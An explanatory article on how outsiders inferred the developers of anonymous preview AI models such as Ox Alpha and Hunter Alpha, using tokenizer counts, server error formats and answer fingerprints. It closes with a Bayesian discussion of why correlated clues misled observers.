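# Inferring who built a frontier AI model from its capabilities, resources and public record

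## What can outsiders try to infer about a model's builder?

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their time, usually come out under the name of their developer, the organisation or person that trained them. Some developers first offer a model for public testing anonymously. Platforms that host these anonymous previews call the models "stealth models". One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to models run by many companies. The model was free, accepted text, images and video, and was good at writing software. OpenRouter wrote in its listing, *Ox Alpha*, that a third party had developed and was running the model and wished to stay anonymous for the time being, and that OpenRouter itself only routed requests.

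Outsiders wanted to know who had made Ox Alpha, whether one organisation had done all the work or had built on the models, designs or outputs of others, and what computing power, money and staff the builder had. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Six days after the launch, the Chinese company Z.ai confirmed what many testers had guessed, that it had made the model, and released it as GLM-5.3-Flash. The builder's resources remained largely unknown, because Z.ai published the model's size and the amount of its training data but not the training cost.

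### How a model comes about and reaches users

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Before the model processes the text, a component called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Developers often build their own tokenizers, so the same sentence may be 20 tokens in one model and 23 in another.

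The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In base training, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the collection contained 30 trillion tokens, according to Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). The result is a base model, which the developer or anyone else with a copy can train further.

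Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion, or about 6%, are active. Z.ai's older GLM-4.5 is only slightly larger, at 355 billion, but has almost twice as many active parameters, at 32 billion. An outsider who knows only a model's total size therefore knows little about what it costs to run. Total size is also not enough to estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Training compute grows with the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and neither can be inferred from the total size.

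A base model continues text but makes a poor assistant. To make it a better one, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, or sets it tasks and reinforces whatever led to success. An organisation that could never afford to train a base model can start from one that somebody else has published. It can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model may pick up habits of phrasing from the model it learned from, and sometimes gives that model's name when a user asks for its own, so the name it gives is weak evidence of who trained it.

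In the last stage, serving, an operator loads the finished model onto servers and opens an API (application programming interface), through which other programs send prompts and receive answers. The same company developed and operated Ox Alpha, but the operator and developer can be different companies. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a download page for the same model, carries a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), an anonymous provider may have developed its model or only hold a licence to it, so a leak of the provider's name would not always reveal the developer.

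Each stage leaves different traces. The tokenizer usually dates from base training, and further training shapes the tone of the answers and what the model refuses to do. Serving affects speed, error messages and the format of the identifiers attached to each reply. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of this sort that sets a model or its servers apart from others. Roo Code, a maker of coding software, had itself hosted an anonymous model. Its *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* advises cleaning up error responses and disguising the identifiers, but accepting that users will discover the tokenizer and the model's behaviour. The traces of serving are therefore the easiest to remove, and they may identify only the operator rather than the builder.

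### Three kinds of evidence

Guesses about who built an unnamed model often begin with attribution by capability, which means naming or describing the builder from how well the model performs. This requires sound measurements of performance, and early ones are often poor. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) reports that a developer, Ben Davis, tested the model on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Ox Alpha scored above 80%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Davis warned that ten tasks were few, and when he ran the full set, Ox Alpha came out about level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. Anyone reasoning from the first result would have wrongly looked for a developer well ahead of both American companies.

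Even a correct score may not identify a model's builder, because several developers may have reached the same level of skill. TechCentral's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) reported speculation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built Hunter Alpha, an earlier preview, but the model turned out to be Xiaomi's.

A second body of evidence is the resource footprint, the outward traces of the computing power, electricity, money and staff that a model needs. The most striking trace for Ox Alpha came from OpenCode, a coding tool that carried the model alongside OpenRouter. OpenCode announced that the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day and would give them away for a week. Few organisations could do that, if the figure was true. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* put actual use at 62 trillion tokens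 over the whole week, less than one day of the advertised capacity, so the test week did not show whether the provider could supply that much. Zhipu AI is Z.ai's former name, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper that took its figures from the company.

Outsiders also can't infer which chips a company used to train a model from the chips it uses to serve it, because a firm can rent hardware for training and serve the model on its own, or the reverse. Z.ai wrote that Chinese chips had handled all of the preview's traffic, but it does not state in its documentation which chips it used to train the model.

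The remaining kind of evidence is the public record, which includes company announcements, filings, research papers, job advertisements and the release dates of earlier models. Companies sometimes disclose facts there that no outside test could have shown. For example, Willison (2026) pointed to a video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing, in which a co-founder explained that the company trains and serves its Claude models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. The record also includes published model designs, which are relevant to how many parties contributed to a model. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka found that some components of Z.ai's model follow Moonshot AI's Kimi models and others follow DeepSeek's. These similarities are consistent with Z.ai reading its competitors' papers and are not evidence that the three companies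 worked together.

Gaps in the record are harder to use, because silence is evidence only to the degree that one would have expected to hear something. Global Times noted a press report that the chips behind GLM-5.3-Flash may have come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and that Z.ai would not confirm the suppliers. An outsider can learn something from the refusal only if a company with other suppliers would have answered, and there is little reason to think it would have.

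### How much a clue is worth

That last point is an instance of a general rule, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times as probable one candidate is as another before we see the clue, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the first candidate built the model, divided by the probability if the second did.

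In an invented case, a model has three possible builders, A, B and C. Based on past behaviour, an outsider thinks A is three times as likely as each of the others to have built it. The odds are 3 : 1 : 1, which gives A a 60% probability. The first clue is that the model writes excellent code. If all three companies had a 90% chance of producing such a model, the likelihood ratio between any two of them would be 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds would not change. The clue fits A very well, but it doesn't help distinguish A from B or C because it fits them equally well.

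Now suppose a tester finds that the model splits text into tokens exactly as A's earlier models do. If A built it, the chance of this is 80%, allowing for the possibility that A changed its tokenizer. If B built it, the chance is 5%. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the odds of A against B rise from 3:1 to 48:1. If A and B were the only candidates, the probability that A built the model would be 98%. But suppose C trains its models on top of a base model that A has published, and so inherits A's tokenizer. The chance of a match is then also 80% for C, and the odds of A against C stay at 3:1. The match is therefore evidence against B but doesn't help distinguish A from C. The odds across all three become 48:1:16, and the probability that A built the model rises from 60% to only 74%.

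The difference between 74% and 98% comes entirely from whether the outsider considered C. People are most commonly overconfident about an unnamed model because they check how well the evidence fits their favourite candidate but not the others, or leave no room for a builder who isn't on the list. Counting the same clue twice also causes overconfidence. A second tokenizer test would match for A and C just as the first did, and it would be wrong to multiply by 16 again for B, because the two tests are not independent.

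Past anonymous previews are a reasonable basis for prior odds about who built a model. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists three from OpenRouter: Quasar Alpha was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Sherlock Alpha was Grok 4.1 Fast from Elon Musk's xAI, and Pony Alpha was Z.ai's GLM-5. Hindustan Times also named ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba as companies that launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them. At least six firms from the United States, China and Singapore are known to do this, so a free and anonymous launch barely narrows the list of possible builders.

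### Who needs the answer

Users have the most immediate interest in knowing who built a model, because they are sending their data to an unidentified provider. Early in the preview, OpenRouter's counter showed that Claude Code alone, a tool that reads a programmer's files and sends parts of them to a model, had sent Ox Alpha 1.52 billion tokens. The listing said the provider would keep prompts and answers but not train on them. Riley pointed out that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, evaluation and improvement, while OpenCode advertised the same model with zero retention, from a provider it did not name. The three policies differed, and users could not check whether any of them was being followed.

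Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, thought the terms were more useful to examine than the builder's identity. This is partly right, since a user who reads that a stranger will keep every prompt already has enough reason to withhold confidential code. But the terms are promises, and it is hard to judge how far to trust them without knowing who made them, which country's courts could enforce them and which government could demand the stored data. Stored data can also leak even if nobody trains on it.

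The 14 September version of OpenRouter's agreement addresses part of the worry. It limits training to what each model's listing discloses, replaces the user's identity with a coded identifier, and commits OpenRouter to forbid providers by contract from working out who the users are. The coded identifier does not hide names or passwords in the prompt itself. OpenRouter evidently knows who its providers are even when the public does not. The agreement also describes users' content as what they give in return for free access. It bars users from reverse-engineering the models or spreading confidential technical information about the models' performance, so some attempts to identify a model's builder may breach the terms.

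Export controls make the builder's identity legally important. The US Commerce Department placed Zhipu AI on its Entity List in January 2025, as Riley noted. American exporters generally need a licence to supply a company on that list, and the requirement can cover software and technical data as well as hardware. A US firm that sent proprietary code to Ox Alpha may therefore have been dealing with a listed company without knowing it. Officials assessing whether limits on chip sales are working also have reason to ask what hardware a model used.

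Safety rules raise a similar difficulty. If a rule requires the developer of a powerful model to test it or report accidents, a regulator cannot apply the rule until it knows who the developer is. If one company trained the base model, another trained it further and a third runs the servers, the regulator must also decide which of them count as developers.

Finally, forecasters want to know how many actors can build such systems. Ox Alpha did not change the count, because it came from Z.ai, which had released its flagship GLM-5.3 only six days before the preview began. If an unknown newcomer had built it, forecasters would have counted one more actor and might have had to lower their estimates of the money and staff required. Reproductions, which are independent attempts to obtain the same model, method or result, also inform this forecast. If a second group succeeds using published information,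 that shows the first was not the only one able to do it.

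## How can an anonymous model be traced to its developer?

Many testers named Z.ai as the probable builder of Ox Alpha days before the company confirmed it on 26 August 2026. They relied mainly on how many tokens the model split their text into, but also looked at error messages, how the model handled video and how it worded its answers. The main rival theory, that Microsoft had built the model, also came from the tokenizer, so the same kind of test led to a right answer and a wrong one in the same week.

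### Counting tokens

Companies usually charge for API use by the token, so a reply comes with a count of the tokens in the prompt. The count depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, its fixed list of tokens. If "elephant" is on the list, it counts as one token. If it isn't, the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces that are, perhaps "ele", "p", "h" and "ant", and it counts as four. Developers who publish a model normally publish its vocabulary too, so anyone can use a public vocabulary to count the tokens in a text and compare the result with the count returned with an anonymous model's reply.

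The raw count is of little use, because the operator may place hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and these add an unknown number of tokens. The blogger davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, got round this by subtraction. The tester sends a fixed prompt such as "Hello" and notes the count, say 2,014. Then the tester sends "Hello elephant", and the count rises to 2,018. The hidden instructions are the same both times and cancel out:

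tokens in the test string = count(prompt + test string) − count(prompt)

Here the string takes four tokens, which rules out any vocabulary that has "elephant" as a single token. The tester repeats this with a list of strings and scores each candidate vocabulary by how many of the token counts it reproduces. Tokenizers differ most on long numbers, runs of repeated characters, emoji and languages other than English, so a good list includes many of them.

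Pony Alpha, the preview on which davedean tried the method, appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. He already had a suspect. People online expected Z.ai to release GLM-5 that month, while OpenAI and Anthropic had both just released new models and were unlikely to have another one ready. He sent 17 strings and compared the results with the vocabularies of GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. GLM-4 matched on 16 strings, Qwen2.5 on 11, and the other two on 10 each. Six of the strings give an idea of the differences:

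| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An English sentence about a quick brown fox | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The digits 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A Chinese sentence of 15 characters | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| A pair of control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

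On six of the 17 strings, including the English sentence, all four vocabularies gave the same count as Pony Alpha. Those strings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't help in choosing between the candidates, but they account for six of the ten or eleven matches that each wrong candidate got. On the other 11 strings, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four times each.

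Only two strings, the row of digits and the pair of control markers, matched GLM-4 and nothing else. Control markers are special tokens that a developer reserves for structuring the text a model receives. Such a marker is one token in a vocabulary that contains it and many tokens in any other. Control markers are therefore some of the most useful test strings, since two developers are unlikely to invent the same ones by chance.

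GLM-4 failed only the emoji test. davedean took this as a sign that the developer had slightly updated the GLM-4 tokenizer, which he thought made a new model more likely than a further-trained GLM-4. He was confident that Pony Alpha's tokenizer was very similar to GLM-4's, and a little less confident that the model was Z.ai's. He could not determine from the test which GLM model it was, because developers tend to reuse a tokenizer from one model to the next, so he took the name GLM-5 from release rumours. The Express Tribune (2026) later reported that Z.ai had confirmed, five days after Pony Alpha appeared, that it was part of the GLM-5 system.

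### The same test on Ox Alpha

In August, Joseph Elstner ran a larger version of the test on Ox Alpha, with 95 test strings and 14 candidate vocabularies. The older GLM vocabulary matched on 84 strings, and the best candidate from outside the GLM family matched on 46. He then added the GLM-5 vocabulary to the list, which matched on all 95.

GLM scored 84 with 11 misses, so Elstner would have ruled it out if he had required a perfect match. A score far above the others but short of perfect usually means that the right vocabulary is closely related to one on the list. Pony Alpha, which turned out to be GLM-5, scored 16 out of 17 for the same reason. Both scores reflected differences between the older GLM vocabulary and the new one, so davedean had detected a trace of that change in February, while the model was still anonymous.

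A perfect score on 95 probes rules out coincidence. If a wrong vocabulary matched each probe with probability 46/95, and the probes were independent, it would match all of them about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The probes aren't independent, since strings in the same language tend to match or fail together, but the chance is negligible on any reasonable assumption. Another company could still have used the GLM-5 vocabulary on purpose. A firm that further trained a published GLM-5 model, for example, would also have scored 95.

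Other testers reported similar results. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises an article Turner posted on X on 25 August, collecting measurements by several people. In one, Ox Alpha's counts matched those of GLM-5.3 on all 50 strings. Xiaomi's MiMo matched Ox Alpha on 18, Google's Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi on 9 each. Turner had not rerun the tests, and Tabbit, a browser maker, marks the figures as unverified. Even if they are accurate, they add little to Elstner's result because they measure the same trait.

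The video measurements in Turner's article are more useful because they concern a different component. A model that accepts video has to turn the frames into tokens, and the number of tokens depends on how the developer samples and shrinks the frames. Four clips produced 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens on Ox Alpha, and exactly the same counts on GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model for images and video. Four clips are a small sample, but a developer who had borrowed only GLM's text vocabulary would have had no reason to match those counts.

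This evidence was not enough to establish which GLM model Ox Alpha was, and no model on Z.ai's public list matched it. GLM-5.3 could take in a million tokens but only of text, while GLM-5V-Turbo handled video but took only 200,000 tokens. Turner's article identified Ox Alpha only as a GLM-family model on Z.ai's servers. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* that the vision and video abilities suggested an upgraded, unreleased variant of GLM-5.3. The model was indeed unreleased, and TechNode described it as the first in the GLM-5 series to handle text, images and video natively. But it was much smaller than GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters against 743 billion, even though some users had remarked on its "big model feel". Testers could therefore identify the family correctly and still be badly wrong about the size, which matters when estimating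 a model's cost from its family.

### Why one tokenizer analysis pointed to Microsoft

Confidence in the Z.ai theory fell during the preview week. The technology site tbreak reported that a researcher, Robert Lukoszko, had matched Ox Alpha's tokenizer to Microsoft's Phi and MAI models. He believed that this ruled out OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the leading Chinese companies. Wccftech, which had leaned towards Z.ai, now suggested that the model could be an unreleased version of MAI. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter reasoned that Ox Alpha's use of cl100k_base, a vocabulary made by OpenAI, counted against a Chinese origin.

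That last step was a mistake, because GLM's vocabulary itself descends from cl100k_base. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Z.ai made the vocabulary for GLM-4. Z.ai learned new tokens for Chinese and other languages using byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a collection of text. It then merged these tokens with those of cl100k_base into a single list of 150,000. The paper predates GLM-5, so it doesn't establish that GLM-5's vocabulary has the same ancestor. But the GLM-4 and GLM-5 vocabularies agree on 84 of Elstner's 95 probes and 16 of davedean's 17, so Z.ai very probably revised its old list rather than building a new one.

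Vocabularies with a common ancestor agree on some kinds of text and differ on others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Meta also based Llama 3's vocabulary on the one from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is cl100k_base, so GLM-4 and Llama 3 have vocabularies with the same ancestor. In davedean's results, for example, the two agree on 11 of the 17 strings, including every string made up of English words, program code or a web address. They differ on both Chinese strings, the Russian one, the long number and two of the control markers.

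A tester who tried mostly English and code on Ox Alpha would therefore have found a vocabulary very like OpenAI's cl100k_base, and could have concluded that the model's developer uses that vocabulary nearly unchanged. Testing a few Chinese sentences would have corrected this mistake. Lukoszko probably made it in his analysis, but this is conjecture because the press reports of his work don't list the strings he used.

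The inference to Microsoft would have been weak even without GLM, because developers in several countries have built on cl100k_base. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes another Chinese model whose developers started from cl100k_base because it compresses English and many other languages well, then added common Chinese characters and words to reach 158,000 entries. The American model OLMo 2 also builds on it. Traces of cl100k_base in an unnamed model are about as likely if Z.ai built it as if Microsoft did, so finding them should barely change the odds between the two.

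Nobody had refuted the earlier evidence, either: token counts that matched GLM's, the same handling of video, near-identical responses, and Z.ai's habit of testing unreleased models under "Alpha" names. The newsletter listed all of this in the same paragraph where it presented the cl100k_base finding as undercutting the Chinese theories. But an OpenAI vocabulary doesn't affect how a model processes video, and the finding was compatible with the matching token counts. Constantin, writing before the reveal, was more careful and still called Z.ai the leading theory, with Microsoft's MAI as a competing one.

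### The model and its servers

Error messages are mostly evidence about the servers running a model, while tokenizer evidence is about the model itself. Turner's article reported that when testers sent Ox Alpha faulty requests, it returned errors in the style of Spring, a common Java framework for web services, with the numeric codes 1210 and 1214. These errors matched those from Z.ai's public GLM-5.3 service byte for byte. When another company hosted weights from the same family, the errors had a different format, so the format comes from the host's software, not the model.

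Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of Z.ai's GLM models, and its errors matched those of Z.ai's platform. The token counts ruled out a company renting space on the platform for a model of its own design. The errors ruled out a company that had trained a published GLM model further and was running it on its own machines. That leaves Z.ai, or a Z.ai customer who had further trained a GLM model and was hosting it with Z.ai. No measurement described so far could exclude such a customer. The best argument against one was that Z.ai had put GLM-5 on the same marketplace under a similar name six months before.

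Error messages are also easy to rewrite, and Z.ai evidently hadn't rewritten them. The people who run these previews don't always expect to keep the developer's identity secret. According to Roo Code, the team that put Quasar Alpha on OpenRouter wanted only to prevent accidental leaks and discourage casual guessing during a two-week trial. A company that plans to claim its model within days has little reason to build a new tokenizer to disguise it. The developers of Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha were barely hiding, so the success of these methods on those models is a poor guide to how well they would work against a developer determined to stay hidden or plant misleading evidence.

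### Fingerprints in the answers

Some methods ignore token counts and use only a model's answers, which is useful when a provider hides or alters the counts. Language models are bad at choosing at random, so in *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while OpenAI's GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

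Bruckner used ten questions of this sort, which asked for numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and the result of a coin flip. In July 2026 he put each question to 165 models on OpenRouter in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 combinations of question and language. He normally repeated each combination 30 times, or 15 times for the most expensive models. The whole exercise took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

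To compare two models on one question, he used a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the frequencies with which the two models give each answer, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over all the answers. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. If one model always answers 42, and another answers 42 half the time and 57 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. Bruckner averaged this over all 40 combinations. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, and 0.463 between different models.

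He then tested whether the distances reveal a model's family, meaning a line of models with common ancestry. He guessed that each model belonged to the same family as the model nearest to it, and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% for chance. This is too low to settle a dispute over a single model, but accuracy varied widely between families. The method recognised 10 of the 12 GLM models and never mistook a model from another family for a GLM one. It recognised only 6 of the 11 Gemini models, and most of its Gemini guesses were wrong, so a guess of "GLM" deserves far more trust than a guess of "Gemini".

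The method did worst on the group Bruckner labelled "other", 17 models from smaller or unrelated companies, of which it recognised one. It always returns the nearest family, so it tends to assign a model from an unfamiliar developer to a familiar one. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know whether a newcomer built an unnamed model, and more samples per model would not fix it.

Further training can also erase traces of a model's origin. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, yet the Nemotron model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. In other cases the traces survive. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to a published Qwen model as a model normally is to itself. Bruckner presents this last result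 as a statistical anomaly, not an accusation, since differences between a served model and its reference can have innocent causes.

A narrower use of the method is verification, or checking whether a server runs the advertised model. The tester collects answers from the server and from a trusted copy of the model, and accepts the claim if the distance between them is below a threshold. Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally frequent, each happens 7.3% of the time. That is accurate enough for a first check of one claim but not for searching a long list, because a tester who compared an unknown model with 164 wrong candidates at that threshold would accept about 12 of them. Verification also requires a trusted copy of the suspected model, which doesn't exist for an unreleased model.

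The choice of host also affects the answers. For models that two or more companies served, the median distance between hosts was 0.227, well above the 0.140 for a single host. In 10 of the 34 pairs that Bruckner compared, the distance was large enough to overlap with the distances between different models. He also left out preview models and any model whose hidden reasoning he could not switch off, because an answer that follows reasoning comes from a different process. The method is therefore untested on models like Ox Alpha, an anonymous preview of a reasoning model.

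Longer answers contain more information. By Bruckner's account, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributed full chat responses to one of five models with 97% accuracy. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identified 42 model versions with eight specially designed queries. These figures are not comparable with Bruckner's 59.5%, because choosing among known models is easier than placing a model the classifier has never seen. A provider can also learn to recognise specially designed queries and treat them differently, whereas a request for a random colour looks like ordinary traffic.

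At least one tester applied an answer-based method to Ox Alpha itself. The search marketing firm DEJAN, in DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, compared its writing with that of known models by means of file compression. A compression program such as gzip saves space by storing a repeated phrase once and then referring back to it, so two texts with similar wording take up less room together than two unrelated ones. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance is

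NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two samples compress to 10 and 12 kilobytes separately. If they compress to 15 kilobytes together, the distance between them is 5/12, or about 0.42, and if they compress to 20, it is about 0.83. DEJAN's classifier identified GLM as the nearest match by this measure. This result agrees with the token counts and is based on a different trait. Alone, it would have been weaker evidence than the token counts, because another company's model could have picked up GLM's phrasing through distillation.

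### Models' statements about their own identity

The most direct approach is to ask the model who made it. DEJAN found that Ox Alpha had hidden instructions to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. In one of the firm's tests, it nevertheless answered, correctly, that it was GLM, made by Z.ai. The firm's published record of the test shows that the text it had sent did not mention GLM or Z.ai, so the model was not simply repeating a name from the question.

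Testers would have been unwise to rely on Ox Alpha's description of itself to identify its developer. A model names a developer only because the name appeared in its training examples or because the operator supplied it in the instructions. Ox Alpha's description changed with the text it was given, and the operator controls much of that text. An operator who wanted to mislead testers could have written a competitor's name into the instructions as easily as "ox-alpha".

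Even if the name came from training, another company could have built the model by distilling a GLM model or training one further. So the statement supported what the token counts had already shown, that Ox Alpha was closely related to GLM, but it was much weaker evidence that Z.ai had done all the training. The server errors were more useful on that point.

Even a model's accurate statements about itself can mislead. CCStartup's *Mystery AI model Hunter Alpha may be DeepSeek V4 in disguise* (2026) reports on a Reuters test of Hunter Alpha, the anonymous preview that turned out to be Xiaomi's. The model described itself as Chinese, gave May 2025 as its training data cutoff, and declined to name its maker. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same date. A model from any developer that stopped collecting data around then could have given that answer, but people who already suspected DeepSeek could take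 the match as confirmation.

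## Why was Xiaomi's anonymous model taken for DeepSeek's?

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, five months before Ox Alpha. Many users decided it was V4, DeepSeek's next model. *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* (Baptista, 2026) traces the interest in V4 to the year before, when DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models set off a worldwide fall in technology shares.

On 18 March the phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that it had built Hunter Alpha. Xiaomi described it as an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, a model for running agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By then Hunter Alpha had processed more than a trillion tokens for users.

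### The clues that pointed to DeepSeek

OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026), the model's listing, gave its size as one trillion parameters and its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as a million tokens. Both figures matched what the Chinese press expected of DeepSeek's V4, but the press was wrong about the size. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the two versions DeepSeek released on 24 April at 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters.

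The press was right about the million-token window, which both versions of V4 have. But DeepSeek's competitors could also build models with a window that long or with a trillion parameters. Z.ai had released GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, a month before Hunter Alpha appeared.

Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds AI agents, told Reuters that the model stood out because it was a free reasoning model with a long context window. Only a provider with money to spend could offer that. DeepSeek, whose parent company is a hedge fund, matched that description, but so did a large manufacturer like Xiaomi.

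Hunter Alpha's answers in the Reuters test also described it as trained mainly on Chinese text, according to The Express Tribune, which carried the story. This counts against American developers, but any Chinese company's model could have given the same answer.

Hunter Alpha gave its data cut-off as May 2025, the same as DeepSeek's chatbot. This is weaker evidence for V4 than it looks, because the chatbot was running an older model. Companies usually collect newer text for a new flagship, so there was some reason to expect V4 to give a later date. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* quotes a Reddit user's better argument that the date matched early reports about V4 itself, but those reports were rumours too.

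Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who had analysed the model, thought the strongest signal of its origin was probably its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. He argued that the style of this reasoning is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a developer trained the model. If he was right, a model built by DeepSeek would quite probably reason in DeepSeek's style. How much the style reveals depends on how many other companies train their models similarly, which he didn't address in his published remarks. Other developers disagreed about whether the reasoning resembled DeepSeek's. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), a blog post from just before the reveal, reports that some saw R1's methods in it while others found structural differences that suggested a separate origin.

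The last clue was timing. DeepSeek had missed five expected release dates for V4, by the blog's count, and Chinese outlets now expected it in April. A public test in March would have fitted that schedule, and V4 did come out in April. But the timing pointed to DeepSeek only if other companies were less likely to have a model nearly ready. Outsiders can't judge this well, because they hear much less about the plans of companies that aren't so closely watched.

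### The evidence against DeepSeek

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, told Reuters before the reveal that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. He had found that Hunter Alpha differed from DeepSeek's existing models in its token-related behaviour and its architecture, or internal design.

Ozkul's evidence from token behaviour was stronger than his evidence from architecture. Developers tend to reuse their tokenizers, so a mismatch would have been surprising if DeepSeek had built Hunter Alpha. They change architectures more often. The real V4 introduced a new way of handling long texts, so it too would have differed from the models Ozkul used for comparison.

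Reuters dropped Ozkul's finding when it rewrote the story after Xiaomi's announcement. The later version, which The Standard also carried, keeps only his remark that the speculation was understandable given the timing and the advertised capabilities. Anyone who read only that version would think he was excusing a mistake that he had actually avoided.

Testers also found heavier censorship and weaker mathematics than in earlier DeepSeek models, according to Intelligibberish. A Reddit user cited by NDTV thought the model was no better than Meta's Llama 3, and so too weak to be DeepSeek's. He was right that DeepSeek hadn't built it, but he underestimated its ability. Xiaomi says the finished MiMo-V2-Pro ranked eighth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. An early test build may have been worse, but it is unlikely to have been as weak as Llama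 3.

### Multiplying clues that have a common cause

Each clue seemed to favour DeepSeek a little, and together they felt overwhelming. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the only candidates are DeepSeek and Z.ai, and an outsider starts by thinking them equally likely. The outsider then estimates how probable each clue would be under each company:

| Clue | If DeepSeek built it | If Z.ai built it | Likelihood ratio |
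|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Million-token context window | 72% | 36% | 2 |
| Preview in the month before V4 was due | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Stated data cut-off of May 2025 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Reasoning in the style of R1 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Describes itself as Chinese | 95% | 95% | 1 |

If the clues are independent, the outsider can multiply the ratios, in line with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

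2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 48

None of the clues is strong, but multiplied together they give odds of 48 to 1, or a 98% probability, that DeepSeek built the model.

The clues are not independent, though. A company's flagship model for agents is likely to be very large and also to accept very long texts. Suppose a March preview from DeepSeek had an 80% chance of being a flagship of this kind, because V4 was due, while one from Z.ai had a 40% chance, because GLM-5 had only just come out. Suppose also that a flagship from either company has a trillion parameters with probability 75% and a million-token window with probability 90%, and that smaller models have neither. These assumptions give exactly the percentages in the first two rows of the table. The probability of seeing both features together is then

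DeepSeek: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54

Z.ai: 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.27

The ratio for the size and the long window together is 2, whereas multiplying their two rows gave 4. The size already shows that the model is a flagship, and a flagship from either company is equally likely to have a long window. The timing shouldn't count again either, because the expected release of V4 is why DeepSeek started at 80%. So the size, window and timing together contribute a factor of 2, not the 8 that simple multiplication gave.

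The cut-off date and the reasoning style may also have a common cause, since another company's model could have picked up both through distillation from DeepSeek's models. If a Z.ai model would reason like R1 only through such distillation, then one that does so is as likely as a DeepSeek model to state the same date. In that case the date adds no evidence beyond the style, and together they favor DeepSeek over Z.ai by a factor of 3, rather than the 6 given by simple multiplication.

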